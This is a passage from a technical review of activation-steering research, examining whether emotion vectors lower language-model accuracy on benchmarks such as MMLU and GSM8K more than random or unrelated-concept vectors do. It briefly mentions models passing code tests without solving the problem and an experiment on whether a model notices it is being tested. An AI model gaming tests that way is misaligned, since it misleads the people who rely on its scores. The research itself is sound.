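Whichever explanation is right, a random vector is a lenient comparison. If a joy vector lowers accuracy more than a random vector of equal length, any meaningful vector may cause the same extra drop. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since it measured internal changes after an altered token in five-token prompts and did not score answers. Random vectors can also do harm at high strength, as *Cross-Family Universality* shows, where they made mathematics accuracy collapse.

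### Accuracy at rising strength

In October 2024, Anthropic reported an early test of many vectors on a knowledge benchmark. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

For all 29 features, accuracy was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Some features concerned gender bias, others abortion or political neutrality, and the shared range suggests that beyond a certain point the damage depends more on steering strength than on what the feature represents. But the features all came from related subjects and one autoencoder, so a feature for joy could have a different range. The accuracy figures were also noisy, because the company estimated them from ten sampled answers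 per question.

At steering strengths that left MMLU accuracy intact, a feature's meaning clearly affected the model's answers. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias raised a measure of age bias by 13%, so steering can also change answers to questions that seem unrelated to the feature.

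Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, using a set of evaluations called SteerScope. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The vectors represented up to 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, so most were off-task for any given exam question. Each concept had 72 pairs of training responses, and in each pair one response contained the concept and the other did not.

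Most methods that add a vector ran at 14 strengths from 0.2 to 5. At each strength, the MMLU test used 20 questions for each of the 500 concepts, or 10,000 answers. The MATH test used 20 problems from the easiest of the benchmark's five levels for each of 50 concepts, or 1,000 solutions. Sampling error is therefore roughly ±1 point on MMLU and ±3 points on MATH, much smaller than in most of the emotion studies.

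Stronger steering generally made the concept more visible and the side effects worse, though some methods showed gains at low strength. Yang and colleagues summarised the side effects as the average loss on eleven measures, including MMLU and MATH, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, learns how strongly to steer each token. It raised the concept's visibility, scored from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. The average loss was 0.11 and 0.12 respectively, or 11 and 12 percentage points.

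No steering method made the concept more visible than a well-written prompt did without causing a larger average loss. This result barely depended on how the researchers weighted the eleven measures, unless they put nearly all the weight on a few of them. Even then, the result held in 89% of trials on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

The average also covers fluency, bias and refusals, so it doesn't show how much knowledge or mathematical accuracy the models lost. Yang and colleagues present the MMLU and MATH results as curves, without a table of scores. Methods that compute a direction from averages, which is how most emotion vectors are made, generally did more harm for the same effect than methods that learn a direction by training.

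### A comparison vector from shuffled labels

SteerScope includes a comparison vector that comes from real activations but represents no concept. The researchers randomly divided each concept's training responses into two groups and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. The table shows how much this vector and an ordinary difference of means lowered the quality of open-ended English answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance to the instruction.

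| Model | Vector | Strength | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.265 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Shuffled labels | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference of means | 1.2 | 0.138 | 0.379 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Shuffled labels | 1.4 | 0.026 | 0.016 |

The shuffled vector did almost no damage, even at slightly higher nominal strengths. This agrees with Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who found that differences between randomly paired activations behave like random directions.

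However, the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because shuffling makes the vector shorter as well as meaningless. With 72 responses that contain the concept and 72 that do not, a random split might put 39 of the concept responses in one group and 33 in the other. The difference between the groups' averages would then contain only about 8% of the original concept vector, plus some noise. Yang and colleagues don't report matching the vectors' lengths, so a strength of 1.0 may have changed the model's activations much less with the shuffled vector.

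The way they chose the strengths could also favour the shuffled vector. For each method, they took the strength with the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency. A shuffled vector can't reliably express the concept, so this rule is unlikely to pick a strength that harms fluency. A fair test of general disruption would give both vectors the same length and compare them at every strength.

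### Which layers receive the vector

Spreading a vector over all layers can do far more harm than concentrating it in two. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the two options in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in both cases using vectors from linear probes trained on the GoEmotions dataset. They measured the emotional effect as the share of open-ended answers that GPT-4o labelled with the intended emotion.

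- In layers 16 and 17 at strength 5.0, the vectors produced the intended emotion in 74.5% of answers, with the fluency of 4.3 out of 5 mentioned earlier.
- In every layer at strength 0.55, they produced it in 69.9% of answers, and fluency was 1.6.

Injecting the vector into all 32 layers at 0.55 per layer looks about nine times weaker than injecting it into the two middle layers at 5.0 each, but it could add up to a larger total, 32 × 0.55 = 17.6 compared with 2 × 5.0 = 10. A fixed push may disrupt the lower layers most, because the residual stream vectors are usually shorter there. These layers also do the early work of interpreting the words, which the later layers depend on.

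Injecting a vector into every layer doesn't always ruin the text. The researchers derived another set of vectors from everyday sentences paired with emotional versions of the same sentences. At the same strength of 0.55, these vectors produced the intended emotion in 72.7% of answers, with a fluency of 4.5. The pairing may have removed irrelevant differences in topic and style, leaving less in the vectors to interfere with other processing.

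Even so, the model with these vectors failed at the simpler task of picking its current emotion from a list. It chose the intended emotion only 1.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the GoEmotions vectors in two middle layers. Fluent text therefore doesn't show that a steered model can still handle multiple-choice questions. A study that checks steered models only for fluency before testing them on MMLU could mistake this kind of failure for a loss of knowledge.

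### Which tokens receive the vector

The choice of tokens can matter even more. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, studied what a model does when a passage in the prompt contradicts a fact from its training. They steered models to follow the passage, a behavior unrelated to emotion, and then measured how this affected MMLU and GSM8K scores.

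The researchers compared two ways of choosing sparse-autoencoder features. An earlier method, SPARE, adds and removes many features across several layers. Their own method, Key Path Identification (KPI), adds the 8 to 15 features that seem to matter most. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using features they selected on Macnoise, one of their two datasets.

| Benchmark | Steered tokens | Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
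|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | Unsteered | 64.1 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| MMLU | Last prompt token | SPARE | 64.2 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| MMLU | Last prompt token | KPI | 64.2 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| MMLU | Every token | SPARE | 24.2 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| MMLU | Every token | KPI | 63.3 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K | None | Unsteered | 38.2 | 40.9 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K | Last prompt token | SPARE | 33.1 | 37.8 | 53.0 |
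| GSM8K | Last prompt token | KPI | 35.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |

Steering only the last prompt token with SPARE left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, but steering every token reduced it to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models also began to produce fragments of web addresses. Steering every token with KPI did much less harm, although it lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by about 9 points when the features came from the other dataset. The harm therefore depends on both the number of steered tokens and the choice of vector.

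The likely reason is that steering every token changes how the model processes the question. Steering only the last prompt token leaves the processing of earlier tokens unchanged, so the model can still use their representations through attention.

Altering one token can also lower accuracy. With SPARE, Gemma-2-9B lost 9.6 points on GSM8K but only 0.7 on MMLU. Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger loss. The difference fits the earlier arithmetic about long solutions, because the altered token remains available to every later step. However, the benchmarks also differ in subject, and Zhang and colleagues did not test GSM8K with steering at every token.

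Emotion studies often steer every token. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did so, and Anthropic's 2024 test also applied its features to the user's question. Anthropic lists this as a limitation and suggests steering only the tokens of the model's reply. The model would then process the question without steering, so any remaining loss of accuracy would have to arise while it writes its answer.

### Why "moderate" strengths are hard to compare

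Besides the scaling differences described earlier, some studies don't measure steering strength against the residual stream at all. Zhang and colleagues, for example, multiply a coefficient by each feature's largest recorded activation. With Macnoise, the coefficient was 0.9 for Gemma-2-9B and 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The main feature's largest activation was 60.3 in Gemma and 5.5 in Llama, so the amounts added were about 54 and 8. Gemma received the larger addition despite its smaller coefficient, although its residual stream may also have a larger norm.

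The table lists strengths that researchers accepted or selected as workable.

| Study | Strength | What the number multiplies | Where the vector goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 to 5 | A fixed step along a feature's direction | Every token, including the prompt |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | 5.0 | A vector of length 1 | Layers 16 and 17, every token |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | 0.55, for some vectors only | A vector of length 1 | Every layer, every token |
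| Yang and colleagues, PCA method | 0.8 on the 2B model, 5.0 on the 9B | The method's own steering vector | Layer 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 0.9 | Each feature's largest activation | Eight features in layers 24 to 28, last prompt token |

Even within one study, the same method can need very different strengths on different models. The PCA method in SteerScope steers along the main direction in which the activations of the concept's examples vary. Its best strength was 0.8 on the smaller Gemma model and 5.0, the highest the researchers tried, on the larger one. They steered layer 20 in both, but that layer is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger.

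Converting every strength to a fraction of the residual stream's length would solve only part of the problem, because later layers can respond more strongly to one direction than to another at the same relative strength. A vector's effect also depends on the prompts. Yang and colleagues computed their vectors from English text and then used them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instructions. On the smaller model, the difference-of-means vector lowered relevance by 0.27 in English and by an average of 0.61 in the other languages at the same strength, while its effect on the concept hardly changed.

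Two studies can therefore both test joy at a "moderate" strength while one model is still in the range where steering has little effect and the other is well past it. If accuracy rises in one study and falls in the other, the difference in effective strength could fully explain the disagreement.

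## Whether the accuracy loss is specific to emotion

Steering vectors applied at the same nominal strength can disturb a model by very different amounts, so a drop in accuracy under a joy vector does little to show that the loss is specific to emotion until researchers test other vectors the same way. Few studies report enough data to calculate the emotion-specific loss, and the result depends heavily on the comparison vectors.

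### Calculating the loss

The definition is

emotion-specific loss = mean accuracy under the comparison vectors − accuracy under the emotion vector

In an invented example, a model scores 70% without steering and 58% with a joy vector. The researcher also injects 19 comparison vectors, one at a time, at the same layers and tokens, and the model's scores average 60%. The joy vector lowers accuracy by 12 points. The comparison vectors lower it by 10 points on average, which is the general disruption, so the emotion-specific loss is 2 points.

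The average hides how much the comparison vectors differ from each other. Suppose the model scored 58% or lower with seven of the 19. If joy were just another vector of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking from most to least harmful. Its chance of landing in the first eight places would be 8/20, so p = 0.40, and the researcher would have no grounds for calling joy special. In general, if k of n comparison vectors do at least as much harm as the emotion vector,

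p = (k + 1)/(n + 1)

With 19 comparison vectors, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A researcher who tests six emotions and divides the 0.05 threshold by six to correct for multiple tests needs at least 119 comparison vectors.

The choice of questions adds sampling error. On 500 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the emotion-specific loss in the example. Using the same questions for every vector removes part of this error, because a hard question tends to be hard in every run.

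Comparing a steering vector with only one random vector can give a misleading estimate of its effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the researchers steered the open model OLMo towards and away from a category of story content labelled SOCIAL. At one of the higher strengths, the intended vector raised the measure by 17.1 percentage points compared with no steering. A random direction lowered it by 6.6 points, so the intended vector's effect was 23.7 points when compared with that direction, and would have been different with another random direction.

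In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) compared a valence vector with 50 random directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They added the vector at 5% of the activations' length and measured how far it shifted the model between labelling tweets positive and negative. The shift was 0.112, about twice the random directions' median of 0.057, but the strongest random direction reached 0.187. After they removed the main direction of variation in neutral text from the vector, much as Anthropic does, its shift rose to 0.393, larger than that of any random direction.

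### Choosing the comparison vectors

The table ranks four comparisons from weakest to strongest. Each row assumes that joy lowers accuracy more than the comparison vectors do.

| Comparison vector | What the extra loss rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | An effect of length alone | Any meaningful vector might do as much harm |
| Difference between randomly divided texts, rescaled to the same length | An effect of length, or of ordinary variation in the activations | Any meaningful vector might do as much harm |
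| Unrelated concepts, extracted by the same recipe, at the same length | An effect that meaningful vectors have in general | The model may respond more strongly to joy than to those concepts |
| Unrelated concepts, scaled to change the output on neutral text as much as joy does | An effect of overall disturbance | Something that accompanies joy, such as an informal style |

Random directions tend to be too mild a comparison because the later layers respond more to meaningful ones, but they can still reduce accuracy. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that varies the steering strength with the context. When the researchers used this method with random directions and tuned it for GSM8K, average accuracy over 11 tasks fell by 9 to 13 points. The tuning favored one task over the others, so the drop isn't typical of random vectors. It does show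 that a random comparison is informative only at the strength used for the emotion vector.

Vectors made from shuffled labels are only slightly better controls than random directions, and only if the researcher restores the length that shuffling removes. Vectors for unrelated concepts are much better controls. A researcher could extract vectors for legal jargon, gardening or the Middle Ages from stories written to the same specification as the joy stories. Testing twenty such concepts would show how much steering with a meaningful vector usually lowers accuracy. The list should exclude emotionally charged concepts, such as weddings, and concepts relevant to the questions, such as counting.

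Even then, the model may respond more strongly to joy than to gardening at the same length. The researcher can correct for this by running both vectors on neutral text, such as encyclopaedia articles, and measuring how far each one changes the next-token probabilities. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the unsteered probability of each possible next token, q is the steered probability, and the sum covers all tokens. The researcher averages D over many positions in the text. For small pushes, it grows roughly with the square of the strength. If joy at strength 10 gives an average of 0.08 and gardening at strength 10 gives 0.02, doubling the gardening strength to 20 should bring the two level. The researcher would then compare their scores on GSM8K.

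Matching vectors by how much they change the output can overcorrect. A joy vector might change many adjectives in an encyclopaedia article without changing its facts, and a gardening vector scaled to change as much text could then reduce accuracy more than it would in a fair comparison. If a joy vector reduced accuracy more than vectors for unrelated concepts, both when the vectors had equal length and when they changed the output equally, that would be strong evidence of an emotion-specific loss.

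The comparison also needs a suitable steering strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, in which steering vectors for non-emotional behaviours lowered MMLU accuracy by only a couple of points at strengths of +1 and −1. If an emotion vector lowered accuracy by 10 points and vectors for other concepts lowered it by two, the difference would be easy to see. At very high strengths, every vector may reduce the model to guessing, which scores about 25% on MMLU. The emotion-specific loss would then be close to zero whatever the vectors represent.

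### Random features in E-STEER

E-STEER provides the clearest evidence that the loss depends on more than the vector's length. Sun, Li and colleagues repeated their LogiQA test with randomly selected autoencoder features in place of the ones they had chosen for emotion. The spread in accuracy along the valence scale fell from 34.1% to 3.4% of the average accuracy. If average accuracy was about 55%, the spread fell from about 19 percentage points to 2.

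The length of the added vector can't alone explain why accuracy varies more with emotion features than with random ones, because E-STEER adds vectors of the same length for both at a given setting. If any vector of that length made later layers fail, the random features would have caused a similar spread. The random features' actual spread of 2 points across several settings could even be sampling error.

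The check doesn't show that emotion is responsible, because the chosen features differ from the random ones in other ways. The chosen features respond together to a difference between prompts, so their sum points in a direction that the model uses. Randomly selected features might respond to Portuguese verbs, semicolons and football, and their sum represents nothing in particular. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's results, such a mixture should disturb the model less than a single meaningful direction of the same length. A fairer test would use the same procedure to choose features from prompts labelled "formal" and "informal". If those features produced a spread of 30%, emotion would account for only about 4 of the 34.

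The researchers also replaced only half of the chosen features, which reduced the spread along valence to 6.6%. They take this intermediate result as confirmation that the chosen features produce the effect. If the features' directions are at right angles and have equal weights, the half-replaced vector pushes half as far along the original direction. Under those assumptions, half the push gave a fifth of the original spread, which is consistent with damage rising faster than steering strength. One setting with the half-replaced features also produced a sharp drop in accuracy, which the researchers treat as an isolated deviation. The drop fits poorly with their account, since a vector with half its emotional content removed should reduce accuracy less.

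Valence gives the most favourable result of the three scales. Using random features reduced the variation by 90.0% for valence, but by 70.9% across all three scales. If the overall figure is a simple average, the reduction averaged about 61% for arousal and dominance, so random features still produced nearly 40% of the original variation on those two scales. Sun, Li and colleagues don't report how many random selections they tried. With only one, the rank test could not give a p-value below 0.5.

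If a valence vector raises accuracy when added and lowers it when subtracted, that also doesn't show that the effect is specific to emotion, because some vectors unrelated to emotion behave the same way. When Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of steering vectors for ordinary concepts in the smaller Gemma-2 model, some small gains on MMLU disappeared or became losses. They infer that the concept interacts with the ability being tested.

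### Fourteen styles on a knowledge test

Emotion fares worse in a comparison with many meaningful vectors. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, used Goodfire's Auto Steer tool to steer two Llama models towards 14 styles. Given a description such as "be funny", the tool generates examples with and without the style, finds the autoencoder features that distinguish them, and sets target values for those features. The steered models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the 57 subjects, writing out their reasoning before choosing an option.

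The table shows average accuracy over all 14 styles.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 64.1% | 85.5% |
| Style requested in the prompt | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 73.4% |
| Both | 52.9% | 79.0% |

With Auto Steer on the smaller model, accuracy for the "emotional" style was 33.3%, about 31 points below the average without any style. It was similar for "humorous" (32.2%) and lower for "educational" (24.7%), but much higher for "concise" and "diplomatic" (both 60.8%) and "persuasive" (61.4%).

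The emotion-specific loss, as defined at the start of this section, is roughly 14 of the 31 points lost. This estimate uses the 46.3% average for all 14 styles, which implies an average of about 47.3% for the other 13. The loss looks substantial, but at least two of the 13, "humorous" and "educational", reduced accuracy at least as much, so the rank test gives a p of at least 3/14, or 0.21. The 13 also include "empathetic" and "motivational", which are poor comparisons because they have emotional content of their own.

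With 171 questions, the standard error of a score near 33% is about 3.6 points, so the gap of 1.1 points between "emotional" and "humorous" could easily be noise. If the scores are treated as independent, the gap of 8.6 points between "emotional" and "educational" is less than two standard errors, while the gap of 27.5 points between "emotional" and "concise" is more than five. The choice of style clearly affects accuracy, but the harmful styles don't divide neatly into emotional and unemotional ones.

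The accuracy loss may instead depend on how far a style departs from the model's normal answers. A judge model scored unsteered answers to exam questions highly for "professional", "analytical" and "diplomatic", and close to the minimum for "emotional", "empathetic", "humorous" and "motivational". A tool that sets features to target values may have to change the activations much more to make an answer funny than to keep it diplomatic. Sprejer and colleagues used the vendor's default settings and did not match the lengths of the resulting vectors, so steering toward "emotional" could have changed the activations more than steering toward "concise".

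The ranking also changed with the model. On the 70B model, accuracy fell to 36.3% with "motivational" but was 62.0% with "educational". If teaching or motivating itself harmed reasoning, the rankings should be more similar across the two models.

Prompting for the same styles did not reduce accuracy overall, which suggests that an emotional or humorous manner does not itself impair reasoning. The prompts also produced weaker styles, with an average rating of 2.98 out of 5 on the smaller model, against 3.34 for Auto Steer. But weaker style does not explain the difference in accuracy on that model, because adding the prompt to Auto Steer raised both the average style rating, to 3.86, and accuracy, from 46.3% to 52.9%. For "emotional", accuracy rose from 33.3% to 50.6%. Sprejer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the way the tool alters activations.

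This result is limited by their design, because they tested one tool at one strength, without random vectors, and only on Llama models. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its choice in the required format, which happened mostly when the text was incoherent. "Emotional" answers averaged 1.8 out of 5 for coherence. Across the whole experiment, answers with coherence near 1 were correct 30% to 35% of the time, so general incoherence is enough to explain a score of 33.3%.

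### Anger and joy at equal strength

If emotion vectors only add noise, joy and anger should do similar damage at the same strength. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a large difference in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They trained classifiers to tell anger from joy and used the classifier weights as a direction. They added a vector of length 1 at three layers and asked the model to write one sentence. Three people who did not know the steering condition rated 80 of these sentences from 1 to 10.

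The joyful sentences averaged 8.45 for coherence and the angry ones 2.43. Only about half of the words in the angry sentences were recognisable English, and roughly 40% of those were expletives. The raters agreed closely, so the gap isn't due to one person's judgment.

For half of the sentences, the joy and anger vectors were the same vector with opposite signs, so their lengths were identical. Coherence was 8.68 when steering towards joy but 2.47 when steering towards anger. This rules out length alone as the explanation for the difference, more directly than the E-STEER check does.

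Choi and Weber suggest that steering towards anger produces activations unlike any that occurred in training, possibly because safety training has suppressed angry text. Another possibility is that an ordinary reply to "Write one sentence" is already mildly pleasant, so steering towards anger moves the model much further than steering towards joy. Choi and Weber did not test a random vector or an unrelated concept, or measure accuracy.

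A difference between two emotions also doesn't establish an emotion-specific loss. Sprejer and colleagues found differences just as striking between "concise" and "educational". If 20 unrelated concepts produced coherence scores from 2 to 9, both anger and joy would fall within the normal range. The difference between anger and joy does show that the loss from steering varies by emotion, so researchers need to calculate the emotion-specific loss separately for each one.

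### Removing emotion directions where emotion matters

When the task is to recognise an emotion, removing emotion directions lowers accuracy more than removing random ones. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They projected out the space spanned by the model's vectors for six emotions while it processed photographs of faces. Its accuracy at naming the emotion fell from 99.3% to 81.4% on one dataset and from 98.6% to 78.1% on another. Removing a random space of the same dimension left both scores at about 99%.

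Two spaces with the same number of dimensions can contain very different amounts of a model's activity. Khan and colleagues had Qwen models classify 600 tweets as positive or negative, and removed from their activations a seven-dimensional space spanned by vectors for eight emotions. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this changed the activations by about 8.1% of their squared length, compared with 0.35% for a random space, so the change from removing the emotion space was almost five times as long.

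The researchers therefore reduced the emotion removal for each example until it changed the activations no more than the random removal did. The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points, and its last column shows the extra loss from emotion removal compared with random removal in this matched test.

| Model | Full emotion removal | Full random removal | Excess | Excess at matched size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
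| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.33 | 0.78 | 8.55 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.67 | 0.46 | 9.21 | 1.10 |

Matching removed most of the apparent effect, but it also made the intervention much weaker. Because the squared change grows with the square of the fraction removed, the matched test removed only about 40% of the emotional component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. It would therefore miss any damage that appears only under full removal.

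The remaining excess is small but probably real for the tweets, where it stayed statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons. On sentences from film reviews, it was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither result was significant after the correction. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism". The emotion space contained 57% to 67% of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, while a random space contained about 1% or less. Removing the emotion space therefore deletes much of the information needed for the answer, as removing number directions might in an arithmetic test.

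Xing and colleagues also did not match the size of the change, so their gap of 17 to 21 points may be too large. Both studies confirm that emotion vectors represent something the model uses when emotion is the subject, but neither shows that the model uses emotion in other tasks, such as multiplying fractions.

Xing and colleagues also tested emotion steering on a question unrelated to emotion. They added emotion vectors at half the average length of the activations, a high dose, and asked the model about either the emotion or the gender of the person in the picture. The steering changed 47% of the emotion answers, and accuracy on that question fell from 98.2% to 52.7%. It changed only 2% of the gender answers, and accuracy fell from 96.1% to 95.0%. Gender accuracy was lowest with happiness (92.5%) and highest with anger (96.9%), the reverse of the pattern in Choi and Weber's sentences.

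A strong emotion vector can thus leave an unrelated judgement almost intact under favourable conditions. The researchers steered only the image tokens, and the measured answer was a single word, so there was little opportunity for errors to build up as they can in a long calculation.

### Emotional wording without steering

Rewording the question can also add emotion, and it avoids any damage from injected vectors. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 problems in six emotional tones while keeping the numbers and their relationships the same. The problems came from GSM8K, MultiArith (another set of arithmetic word problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The researchers tested eighteen models, from one with a billion parameters to GPT-5.4.

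In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, always at 18 miles per hour, which leaves him 18 × (8 − 5) = 54 miles from home. Qwen-2.5-3B answered the plain version and two unemotional rewrites correctly. When the problem described the journey as disgusting and revolting, the model added the hours instead of subtracting them and answered 18 × 13 = 234.

Emotional wording typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, though by less for some of the strongest models. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 97.0% to 95.8% on GSM8K. The table gives the average loss in points across all eighteen models.

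| Benchmark | Disgust | Fear | Sadness | Anger | Surprise | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| MultiArith | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.8 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Mean | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

This study has much better comparisons than most steering experiments. Unemotional paraphrases of about the same length changed accuracy by roughly 1 point on average, in no consistent direction. Archaic and bureaucratic versions caused no drop, so odd or stilted language isn't enough to confuse the models. The models that wrote the emotional versions also turned them back into neutral language without seeing the originals, and the tested models then solved 70% of the problems that emotion had made them miss. The emotional versions must therefore have kept most of the information needed for the answer.

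As a further control, Dokme and colleagues wrote versions with revolting content but no emotion words, and these lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. Nearly all of the 6.4-point loss under disgust is specific to that wording when compared with ordinary paraphrases, but only about 3 points remain when compared with the revolting but unemotional text. The researchers conclude that "affectively loaded" content competes for the model's attention. Vivid content of any kind might do the same, and testing a thrilling or bizarre version without emotion would help separate the two explanations.

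The paraphrases may also have disturbed the models less. In four models, emotional wording moved the final-layer activations three to four times as far from those of the original problem as neutralised or paraphrased wording did. Disgust and fear moved them furthest and also reduced accuracy the most. This pattern fits an effect of emotion and an effect of how far the activations moved equally well, the same difficulty Khan and colleagues found with random spaces.

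These losses don't necessarily carry over to steering. An insult in a problem gives the model extra words to interpret, while a vector shifts every steered token in the same way. Angry wording ranks only fourth in harm, yet the anger vector in Choi and Weber's experiment reduced the text to garbled profanity, which suggests that much of the damage came from the vector and its strength.

The results also seem to conflict with those of Sprejer and colleagues, who found that asking for an emotional style did not reduce accuracy overall. Their prompts kept the exam question in neutral language and requested the style only for the answer, whereas Dokme and colleagues changed the question. Emotion may reduce accuracy more while the model is processing the question than while it is writing the answer. A steering experiment could test this by adding the same joy vector only to the question's tokens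 in one condition and only to the reply's tokens in another.

### How well the evidence supports each reading

Vector length alone does not explain the accuracy losses. Sun, Li and colleagues found that steering vectors of equal length had very different effects on accuracy. Choi and Weber found that exactly opposite vectors, which have the same length, had very different effects on coherence.

The best-supported explanation for large accuracy losses is that any strong, meaningful vector disrupts the model. On the smaller Llama model, steering toward "educational" or "humorous" lowered accuracy as much as steering toward "emotional", while prompting for the same styles caused no overall loss. But none of these studies compared emotion vectors with unrelated concepts at matched strength on a reasoning test. Sprejer and colleagues came closest, but their steering strengths weren't matched,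 which could hide a real difference in either direction.

It is plausible that unpleasant emotions cause an additional, emotion-specific loss of accuracy. The results for wording suggest a loss of a few points, with much larger losses for disgust and fear than for the others. The evidence for such a loss from joy is weak. Joyful wording lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on average, not far above the 1-point variation between ordinary paraphrases, and the joy vector left Llama's sentences mostly coherent.

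In a test of factual recall, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg compared the pain vector with a random vector of the same length and found no difference at all. Steering tends to do the least damage to short factual answers, so this result doesn't rule out a loss on longer problems.

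## What changes in the model's answers when the score changes

When a steering vector lowers a model's score, the model may have stopped giving readable answers, cut its working short, written words that led it off course, or reasoned worse. A score can also rise without better reasoning, because a model that writes code can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from accuracy alone, so they need other measurements.

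### Missing answers and wrong answers

If unreadable answers count as wrong, a model's score is the share of its answers that are readable multiplied by its accuracy on those answers. Suppose a model without steering gives readable answers to 95% of questions and gets 63% of those right, for a score of 59.9%. With a joy vector, it gives readable answers to only 72% of questions and still gets 63% of those right. Its score falls 14.5 points to 45.4%, entirely because more of its answers are unreadable.

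That doesn't quite show that the reasoning is unharmed, because the 23 lost questions may have been harder than the rest. Hard problems need longer solutions, which are more likely to hit the length limit or become incoherent. Suppose the unsteered model had solved only 7 of those 23. It would then have solved 53 of the other 72, or 74%, and the steered model should match that if its reasoning were intact. The steered model got about 45 of them right. In that case, it would have lost 7 correct answers because they became unreadable and about 8 more because its reasoning got worse.

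To separate points lost to worse reasoning from points lost to unreadable answers, a researcher can run the model with and without steering on the same questions and record each answer as right, wrong or unreadable. Comparing accuracy on the questions with readable answers in both runs shows any change in reasoning. Where only the steered answer is unreadable, the number of questions the unsteered model got right shows how many points were lost to unreadable answers. This comparison leaves out reasoning on the problems that the steered model couldn't finish, but running those again with a much higher length limit would recover some of them.

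Researchers can also choose a steering strength at which unreadable answers hardly ever occur. Anthropic did this in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). In an experiment on whether the model notices that it is being tested, the company steered all layers at 0.1 of the typical activation length in the middle layer, which it found was roughly the highest strength that kept degenerate output negligible. A similar check before an emotion experiment would largely rule out missing answers as an explanation for a change in score.

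### Readable answers in E-STEER

Missing answers could explain much of E-STEER's result for valence. Sun, Li and colleagues found a 33.1% gap in valid answers between positive and negative valence, with fewer at negative valence. If that gap is relative, like most in the paper, at most about 75% of the answers at negative valence were valid (100% ÷ 1.331), and at least about a quarter were missing.

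The paper doesn't specify whether its success rate counts those answers as wrong. For code it presumably does, because a program that doesn't run can't pass its tests. For LogiQA and MATH, the researchers define success only as "accuracy". (Sprejer and colleagues did count missing answers as wrong, so their losses include this effect.)

The conclusion could reverse depending on whether the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong or left them out. On the repeat benchmarks, success was 10.0% higher at positive valence than at negative. If unreadable answers were left out, pleasant steering made the model's reasoning 10% more accurate. If they were counted as wrong, and the rate of valid answers was also 33.1% higher at positive valence on these benchmarks, then valid answers were 17% less likely to be correct at positive valence (1.100/1.331 = 0.83). Publishing the numbers of right,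 wrong and unreadable answers at each setting would resolve this.

Missing answers can't explain the losses at the extremes of arousal and dominance. The valid-answer rate was lowest at moderate settings (arousal −3 and dominance +3) and rose towards both ends of each scale, while success fell. The model did best on mathematics problems at dominance +3, where the valid-answer rate was lowest.

Sun, Li and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that ends too early at extreme settings. A solution that stops early fits within the length limit, so the scorer can read it, but its answer is more likely to be wrong.

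### Reasoning that stops early or runs on

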